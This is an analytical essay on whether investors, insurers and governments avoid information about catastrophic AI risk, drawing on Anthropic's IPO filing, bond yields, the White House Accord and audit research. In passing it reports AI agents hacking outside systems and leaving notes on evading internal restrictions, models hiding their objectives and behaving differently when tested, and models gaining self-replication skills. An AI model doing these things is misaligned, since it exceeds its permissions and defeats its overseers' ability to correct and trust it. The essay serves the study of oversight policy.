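Companies seldom publish such minutes. Journalists supplied some further details about OpenAI's incident. The Decoder, citing Reuters, described notes in OpenAI's systems with instructions for agents on getting around internal restrictions, apparently left by an agent for later versions of itself. Officials can demand more information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, and Delaware's justice department followed with a probe, as Baker (2026) reported in November in *Delaware DOJ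 launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. But documents obtained in an investigation don't always become public.

The missing evidence makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One monitors its models carefully, detects 15 incidents and publishes 6. The other detects 2 and publishes neither. Newspapers will call the first company reckless and have nothing to report about the second. OpenAI's record looks bad partly because it looked for the evidence and released it, and a company with a clean record may not be monitoring its models.

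In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's network, as they did later that month, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

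## What market prices and company filings show about investors

A company must disclose its important risks before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic did this on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Investors therefore had several weeks to read a long official warning about AI's risks, including catastrophe, and decide whether to buy.

### Anthropic's prospectus

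Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Axios counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills, 2026).

In the most quoted passage of its SEC filing, Anthropic states that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic attributes the concern to other people and gives no probability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

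Anthropic is more direct about more immediate problems. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. It also warned that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that some have become better at hiding their objectives. It said its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result".

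*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. This matches Amodei's September essay. It also finds that the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

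Yet Amodei had cited the same process as a reason to slow the industry down. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict. Mills quotes the company's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic delayed a training run the next month without waiting for an industry agreement, which gives some support to his second complaint. Either calculated messaging or lawyers' habits would explain why a company sounds calmer when addressing investors than in its chief executive's essays.

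### What a risk factor is for

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

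A warning therefore protects the company that gives it. If Anthropic's shares collapse after an AI disaster, people who bought them will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. Congress has limited companies' liability for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Courts can apply a similar doctrine, called "bespeaks caution", to those.

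Companies have good legal reasons to list too many risks, because adding a paragraph takes little effort and omitting one could cost them billions. The SEC has tried to discourage this by requiring a summary of up to two pages whenever the risk factors run past 15 pages. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's 93 pages of risks are therefore not evidence that its lawyers thought extinction likely.

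Warnings protect a company less when they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a suit accusing Alphabet of warning about possible security failures without revealing one it had already found. Such rulings give Anthropic a legal reason to describe its models' break-ins in detail, whether or not it values openness. They also make this part of the filing more informative than the sentence about humanity.

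Before Anthropic's IPO filing appeared, a commentary on the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe as a risk of regulation, reputational harm and liability, because the rules are written as if losing money were the worst outcome. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that this is roughly what happened. Anthropic lists many harms, but presents them as risks to itself. It even warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

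Investors may not take in what companies disclose. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Loughran and McDonald used SEC server records to show that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times right after its release. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their reports tended to have poor returns in the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Yet prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors missed the changes even though the reports were public and free.

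This looks like inattention, since investors lost money by it and had no obvious wish to stay ignorant. Inattention is unlikely to explain what happened with Anthropic, though, because newspapers put the warning about humanity in their headlines.

### The share sale

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, and Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI models, planned to buy about $10 billion of stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Orders had reached nearly seven times the supply by November 16, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (2026).

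Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They closed just over $97, up 17 percent, although the main US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had come out the day before trading began.

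Buyers were clearly not scared off, but it is hard to conclude much more. Large investors often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. A first-day gain of 17 percent is also close to the average for American companies since 1980, which Ritter puts at a little under 20 percent.

No one can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warning in the prospectus. AI executives had been talking about extinction since 2023, so the warning was hardly news, and investors had already had time to decide how much the risk mattered to them.

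### Why extinction may not affect relative prices

Suppose a share will pay 150 next year and a bond will pay 105 if humanity survives. If humanity doesn't survive, both pay nothing. Ignoring interest and the extra return investors want for taking risks, each asset is worth its payment multiplied by the chance of survival:

| Chance of extinction | Value of the share | Value of the bond | Share ÷ bond |
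|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 105 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 135 | 94.5 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 75 | 52.5 | 1.43 |

The chance of survival appears in both values, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The share is therefore worth about 1.43 times as much as the bond at any probability of extinction below one. An investor who becomes terrified of extinction has no reason to sell the share and buy the bond, or to move the money to a bank account, because all three would be worthless if everyone died. The ratio of the share's price to the bond's would be the same whether investors were perfectly informed about extinction or had never thought about it.

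The cancellation is exact only if the danger is unrelated to how well the company does, which may not be true of AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, an AI company's share pays 300 but there is a 40 percent chance of extinction. If it advances slowly, the share pays 100 and everyone survives. An investor who ignores extinction values the share at 200, or 1.90 times the bond. One who takes it into account values the share at 140 and the bond at 84, a ratio of 1.67. The ratio is lower because the share pays most when shareholders are least likely to survive.

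In principle, an AI company's share price could partly reflect investors' fear of extinction. To detect that fear, an observer would have to know how much profit investors expected in each case. CBS News noted that opinions about Anthropic's profits differ wildly, so a lower price could just as easily mean that investors expected less revenue.

### Catastrophes with survivors

Relative prices should react more clearly to disasters that leave investors alive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a huge AI-driven cyberattack, after which the share pays 20 and the bond still pays 105. The share is then worth 137, and the ratio of its price to the bond's drops from 1.43 to 1.30. The ratio would probably drop further in practice, since investors pay extra for assets that keep their value in bad times.

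Fear of AI could also help push AI share prices up. *Hedging the AI Singularity* (Chen, 2025) considers a sudden leap in AI that is terrible for the typical investor but very profitable for the companies that own it. Someone who fears losing her income to AI might then buy AI shares as insurance. High prices for these shares would therefore be compatible with widespread fear.

A price of $97 for an Anthropic share might reflect investors' optimism, their indifference to a danger that no portfolio can avoid, or their wish to be among those who gain if the outcome is bad.

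### Interest rates

The person in the first example can't protect herself by changing what she owns, but she can save less and spend more while she is alive. If many people did this, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to infer what markets expect from AI. A simple version of the relationship is

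r ≈ ρ + x + γg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's ordinary impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growth matters because people who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now.

Both a wonderful and a fatal outcome should therefore raise long-term rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the link between growth and rates by comparing real rates with growth forecasts across countries. For the link between extinction risk and rates, they drew on earlier research into how fear of death affects saving. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in January 2023. They concluded that markets did not see a high probability of AI bringing explosive growth or extinction in the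 next few decades, so either the markets or the predictions of short timelines were wrong.

The argument works better for explosive growth than for a modest chance of death. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would push it above 30 percent. But a 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is only about 0.35 percent a year, which would raise the rate from 3 to about 3.35 percent. Government deficits or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by more than that. So even if every bond investor agreed with the lower end of Amodei's estimate, outsiders might not be able to tell from interest rates.

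People who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which pushes interest rates down. A mistaken price is unusually hard to correct here, because a trader who bets on higher rates because she expects extinction makes money only if other people become frightened while she still has time to spend it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that betting against long-term bonds pays off as soon as opinion changes, even if the catastrophe is far away. That is true, but she might have to pay to hold the position for years, and few investment funds would let her.

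*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured how US bond yields changed around major releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. If a release made either a boom or extinction seem more likely to investors, long-term yields should have risen. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks, for ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds alike. In the paper's model, the drop means that investors came to expect less growth, to think extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

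Investors may have expected something more dramatic and found each new model reassuringly ordinary. That would resemble normalcy bias if the reassurance was unjustified, but the yields can't show whether it was. They also can't show which extreme investors came to see as less likely, since a boom and an extinction move yields in the same direction. The sample contains only a modest number of releases, and much other news affects bonds over several weeks. Still, if the result holds up, bond investors were paying some attention to AI, and the releases did not make them more afraid of extinction.

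### Insurers

Insurers have reacted to AI much more visibly. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

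An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with one AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

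Anthropic makes a similar point in its prospectus. Nolan quotes the company as warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover.

Insurers are responding to a danger that would cost them money, as one would expect if they were neither avoiding the subject nor explaining it away. To respond this way, they need only believe that they can't estimate or spread the loss, even if they think a disaster is unlikely. They still cover some AI risks. Munich Re, for example, has sold cover for certain AI failures since 2018. Because human extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, insurers' caution doesn't show what they think about that risk.

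Excluding a loss also doesn't prevent it. The insurer is safer, and its customers or their victims bear the loss instead.

### What shareholders and fund managers have been asked

Some shareholder resolutions on AI have won considerable support, but the votes don't show whether investors think AI could kill large numbers of people. About 21 percent of votes at Microsoft in December 2023 backed a report on AI and misinformation, and about 37 percent at Apple in early 2024 backed one on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The best-known surveys have the same limitation. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, 45 percent of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk" (an unlikely event with severe consequences), but their concern was a crash in AI shares.

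Buyers of Anthropic's shares will have little power to make the company answer questions about catastrophic risk. The founders together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. This arrangement protects the company and its founders from shareholder pressure to spend either less or more on safety.

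### Knowing the danger and buying anyway

An investor can fully believe Anthropic's warning and sensibly buy the shares. Suppose she invests $1,000, with a 90 percent chance that her stake triples and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. On average her stake will be worth $2,700, because she can't lose more than she invested. The expected damage to everyone else is $1 trillion. Her purchase barely changes the chance of the disaster, and if she refuses, someone else will buy the shares.

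A small investor who understands the risk reasons like the chief executive who won't stop development alone. The buyers together paid Anthropic and its selling shareholders $81.3 billion, but no small buyer's refusal would have made any difference. She already has accurate information, so a better warning would not change her decision. She would have reason to refuse only if she bore more of the damage or could act together with the other buyers.

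The reasoning is weaker for very large investors. Nvidia's $10 billion was a noticeable share of the money, although Nvidia also profits from selling chips to AI companies. A pension fund with holdings across the economy would lose on the rest of its portfolio if an AI-driven cyberattack shut down hospitals and factories. It has a financial reason to care about harm that Anthropic does to others, so its failure to ask about such harm would be stronger evidence of avoidance than a small investor's. But extinction would be no worse for the fund's portfolio than any other event that wiped it out.

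None of this financial evidence clearly shows motivated discounting. Investors who missed changes in companies' reports gave too little weight to free information, but probably because they weren't paying attention. The insurers and the small buyer respond correctly to their own incentives and leave other people exposed to risk. Anthropic's share price and interest rates are compatible with almost any belief about extinction.

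A direct experiment would be more useful. Researchers could give people Anthropic shares that they couldn't sell for a year, some before reading the risk factors and others afterwards. They would then pay everyone for accurate forecasts of serious AI incidents during that year. If those who owned the shares while reading predicted fewer incidents than the others, ownership would have made them discount the warning, much as knowing their side biased the negotiators in Babcock's experiment.

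## What the record of governments shows

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike most investors, governments can pass laws that force companies to disclose information. To compare what governments have done since the declaration, it helps to ask what each has acknowledged, what information it could have had, whether it looked, and what it did next.

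A new government may reject what an earlier one signed. A leader who openly calls the danger imaginary may be badly wrong, but that is different from acknowledging a danger and then avoiding information about it.

### A president who rejects the warning

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. When reporters then asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he replied that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Erickson and Halpin, 2026, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). He said "we could put guardrails", but added that "whoever wins AI wins".

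Nine days later, Trump promised the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and he rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). By early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

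These open rejections don't show whether Trump weighed the evidence and found it weak or never wanted to see it, because he could have given the same answers either way. Avoidance would be easier to spot where his administration has described a danger in writing.

### The White House Accord

It did so on September 29, when Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

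- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These risks are narrower than extinction, and three of the signers had already disclosed incidents in which their models got into systems they shouldn't have. The Accord doesn't contradict what Trump had said two weeks earlier, because someone could sign it and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense.

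The Accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them: each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

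All four layers are inside the company or report to its board. None of them reports to the government, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies comply. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord does address a real problem, because an auditor who answered to the directors might have brought them such a warning even if executives had dismissed it, but officials could still learn of it only from the press.

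Amodei signed the Accord and called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step but said it left questions open. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. If officials sincerely hold that view, leaving the reports with company boards follows from their policy and is not a sign of avoidance.

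A better test will come when the auditors finish their reports, which the companies are paying for and the government could read at almost no cost. If the officials who negotiated the Accord never ask to see them, that would come close to information avoidance as Golman and colleagues define it. But the officials might have a legitimate reason not to ask, since companies may be less frank with an auditor whose findings go to Washington.

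### What Washington has paid to find out

The federal government also has its own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. A new director started in April and lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

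Two former officials say the center's staff now also report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior people would move there.

This evidence is hard to interpret. A government that stops publishing test results keeps them from the public, but its officials can still read them. Moving testers closer to the president's staff could help bad news reach decision-makers. It could also let those decision-makers soften the news before anyone else hears it, as critics fear.

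The center's budget is harder to defend. Anthropic raised about 8,000 times as much in its share sale, so the federal government can't claim it lacks the money to spend more. Industry opposition doesn't obviously explain the small budget either, because OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. Perhaps no senior official has thought much about it, but outsiders can't tell from a budget whether the cause is neglect or avoidance.

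There is better evidence that the administration wants some information about AI risk. On October 15, a White House task force on AI adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) gives the third as "model control and accountability". Officials who wanted to avoid information about loss of control would be unlikely to order a report that covers it.

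But TEPCO commissioned a study too, and a lot depends on who writes this one. The council members Trump named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who later signed the Accord. They understand the industry but also have a great deal to lose if the answer is frightening.

Congress fits the pattern of acknowledging a danger and doing little better than the president does. Its leaders have acknowledged that the risks are growing, and in September Geoffrey Hinton told senators that they had about a year to act. Yet the United States is keeping what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls a self-regulatory framework. The national policy that the White House (2026) itself proposed was still only a proposal in July. (California has its own frontier AI law, which Ziosi (2026) reviews in *Trust but Verify*.)

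Still, legislators who call witnesses and ask why a testing center has gone quiet are looking for information, so a refusal to listen doesn't explain why they haven't passed a law. The threat of a veto from a president who opposes new rules is probably enough to discourage most members from spending months on a bill.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's ruling party, published an essay arguing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole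 life cycle of AI systems.

The same government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 90 percent uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a country can promote a technology and also regulate its safety. It will depend on what the new standards require.

Since 2023, companies in China have had to test their chatbots and register them with regulators before offering them to the public, but the tests mainly cover forbidden content. A regulator could therefore know in detail what a model will say about politics without knowing whether it would resist being shut down. Officials may have asked about shutdown resistance in private, where foreigners can't see. If the new standards also omit it, after the warning in the party's own journal, avoidance would become a more plausible explanation.

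The essay could also have been written for diplomatic advantage. It is about the global governance of AI, in which China wants a larger role, and warning of a shared danger helps China argue for one. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have better places to publish.

The hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents is a partial exception to Trump's refusal to cooperate. It lets each government hear bad news it hasn't asked for, which is useful if leaders tend not to ask. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so American officials could not have used the hotline to report the break-in during that week.

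### Britain and the European Union

Britain has tried harder than most governments to find out about the risks of AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before and after release, and the ABC News comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year. It also publishes findings. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

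Ministers have been slower to act than the institute has been to report. The institute can't require companies to give it access to their models, so it relies on their agreement. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them. In the meantime, it had adopted a plan to attract AI investment.

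Companies fix weaknesses that the institute shows them, so its work has some effect without a law. But the British government examined the risks, published the results and then left most decisions to the companies. Its record suggests that getting governments to look at the risks is not always the main problem.

The European Union took the opposite order, giving itself powers first. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on developers and, from August 2026, lets the European Commission demand documents from them and run its own evaluations of their models. Developers can't refuse, as they could in Britain. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how thoroughly the Commission will investigate. Its president repeated a warning about extinction from AI in 2023 but later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

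### A report that governments ordered together

After the Bletchley summit, governments also jointly asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. About 100 experts wrote it, and some 30 countries backed it, including China and the United Kingdom. Bengio told TIME that the United States had backed the first edition but not the second.

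The United States' decision not to put its name to the report is evidence about what the administration wants to endorse, but it doesn't show that officials declined to read it. Anyone in Washington can download the report for free. It would be good to know how many ministers, in any country, have read even the summary.

Those who read the report would have learned that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may be too late.

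The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped so many governments agree on it. But this also means that a minister can accept all of its findings without committing to any particular action.

### Weighing the explanations

| | What has it acknowledged? | What could it know? | Has it looked? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; the president dismisses larger ones | Its own test results; soon, the companies' audits | Partly; it ordered a report but keeps its testing center small | A voluntary accord |
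| US Congress | Growing risks | Whatever witnesses tell it or it subpoenas | Yes | Self-regulation continues |
| China | A threat to human survival, in a party journal | Whatever it orders companies to test | Mainly at forbidden content | Plans for laws and standards; continued promotion |
| United Kingdom | Catastrophic harm | Whatever companies agree to show | Yes | Fixes by companies; no bill by the end of 2025 |
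| European Union | Extinction, in a 2023 speech | Whatever it demands under the AI Act | Too early to say | Binding duties, some of them under pressure |

Rivalry is the explanation politicians give most readily, as in Trump's remark about winning. But a government that raced only because it had to should welcome an agreement that also bound its rival, and Trump has turned down both global control and safety work with China. Rivalry could still explain this, because he believes America is ahead, and a leader who expects to win has less to gain from a truce. He may also doubt that anyone could verify one. Still, he seems to act more like someone who wants the prize and doesn't believe in the danger than like someone racing reluctantly.

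Real doubt about the forecasts also explains much of the governments' record, and that doubt is reasonable given how widely experts disagree. But it should make officials want more evidence, at least when it is inexpensive to get. The science advisers' report is consistent with wanting more evidence, while CAISSI's budget is not.

Industry influence is also a plausible explanation. Erickson and Halpin note that the administration has largely embraced AI firms and that those firms have supported Trump's initiatives. The Accord lets the companies hire, and perhaps choose, their own auditors. But the industry is not united. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger testing center and Amodei wants legislation, so an official who wanted to regulate could find some support in the industry.

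Voters in the United States and Britain tend not to reward spending to guard against disasters that never happen. This would lead politicians to prefer a visible signing ceremony to years of testing that voters don't see. Electoral incentives explain China's record less well, because its leaders don't face competitive elections and have still promoted AI faster than they have regulated it.

Together, these explanations account for most of the record without assuming that anyone is afraid of the truth, so avoidance explains less of it than one might expect. The most likely cases of avoidance are questions that nobody with authority seems to be asking, such as whether Chinese models would resist control or what the American auditors will find. We should learn more about both in the next few months than we have in the past three years.

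### Should officials ignore speculative dangers?

Some critics think officials are right not to look very hard at catastrophic AI risk. AI already helps people commit fraud and make deepfakes, and it may be costing people jobs. Ministers have limited time, and these critics worry that attention to extinction takes time away from people who are already being harmed. Britain offers some support for this worry. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias.

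Among the public, at least, concern about existential risk from AI doesn't seem to crowd out concern about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. However, a minister's time is more limited than people's capacity to worry, so the critics could accept this result and keep most of their argument.

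The stronger reply is that finding out about a danger costs far less than acting on it. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that AI will do $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. A testing program costs $80 million, and a useful finding would let them halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $50 billion. The program is then worth funding if its chance of producing such a finding is better than 1 in 625. Testing also helps with present harms, because it can reveal abilities that criminals can use today, such as breaking into computers.

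The critics' objection still holds when the probability is very small. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is only $10 million, and the program isn't worth its cost even if it is certain to succeed. So the disagreement is about how large the risk is. Someone who is confident that it is one in a million can reasonably decline to look into it, but after a year in which AI agents broke out of their tests at several companies, it is hard to see how an official could be that confident without having looked.

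## Institutions that make risk information reach decision makers

An executive can usually avoid information by doing nothing. In the hidden-information game, a participant stays ignorant unless she clicks a button to reveal the information. Similarly, a manager in many companies won't hear about a bad test result unless she asks or someone decides to tell her. Institutions can make avoidance harder by delivering the information automatically, sending in outsiders to look for it or making it safer for employees to report it.

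### Delivering the information by default

In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) varied what participants in the hidden-information game had to do to stay ignorant. When they had to click to learn what their partner would get, 45 percent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25 percent chose ignorance. When the information would appear unless they clicked to block it, only 3 percent blocked it.

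In the second version, learning and not learning took the same effort, so laziness can't explain why a quarter of participants still preferred not to know. In the third version, refusing took only a click but was harder to excuse, because someone who blocks the information can't tell herself that she never got around to looking. This fits the guilt model, although people also tend to accept the default.

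Delivering information by default has a smaller effect on what people do with it. The meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues suggests that showing everyone the consequences of their choices would change about 16 decisions in 100. That is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

An AI company could put the worst safety finding on the first page of the document that its chief executive signs to release a model, so that she would have to see it. But the staff who write the page could soften the wording, and she could still decide that the test was flawed.

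Another approach is to make bad news less threatening. Howell and Shepperd (2012) had participants fill in an online risk calculator for a fictitious disease, then asked whether they wanted to see their result. Participants who had first done an exercise affirming their self-worth were less likely to decline. People usually avoid a result more when it might oblige them to do something unpleasant or when the disease is untreatable, and the exercise eliminated both effects.

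An AI executive may face both conditions at once, since a bad result could require an expensive delay and nobody may know how to fix the model. However, the experiments tested a single decision about a made-up disease, and a board seems unlikely to ask its chief executive to write about her values before a meeting. A board could more easily promise not to hold a bad result against her, though nobody has tested whether this works.

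### Auditors in Gujarat

Delivering risk information to decision makers automatically is of little use if the information is false, and auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, India, where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

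Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The treatment changed several things for the others:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so an auditor couldn't win next year's contract by being lenient.
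- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Factories couldn't withhold payment for a bad report, and auditors didn't have to skimp on measurements to offer the lowest price.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and took the same readings again. These back-checks could catch auditors who took bribes or simply made numbers up.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

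These measures support each other. Suppose a false report is worth b to an auditor, the chance of a back-check is q, and getting caught costs her F. Honesty pays if

q × F > b.

If leniency brings in $1,000 of future business and engineers check one report in five, the penalty for getting caught must be more than $5,000 to deter leniency. Random assignment and central payment remove most of that $1,000 gain, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

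Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and were more truthful in the treatment group, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors.

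The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator, which could shut them down. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The results also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations. In a related experiment published in 2018, the same researchers worked with the regulator to double its inspections of certain factories, and required it to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator mainly punished extreme violators, and its inspectors had been better at finding them when they chose which factories to visit than when the visits were random.

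An AI audit would also be harder to back-check than a chimney reading. A second team with the same model and surrounding software can rerun a test of whether the model will help to make a weapon, but it can't as easily repeat a judgment, based on dozens of interviews, about whether a company is careful.

### Supervisors who work inside banks

Government supervisors can work inside a large bank all year, much longer than the few days an auditor may spend at a factory. There is good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the few largest banks in each district, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of very large ones. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this difference to study the effects of supervision. They found that the more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and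 had steadier results, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden drop in the supervision of savings and loan associations. In 1983 the federal regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move, and examinations fell sharply. Savings and loans in that region then grew faster and took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures cost more. These institutions hadn't chosen to have fewer examinations, so the change in supervision is a likely cause.

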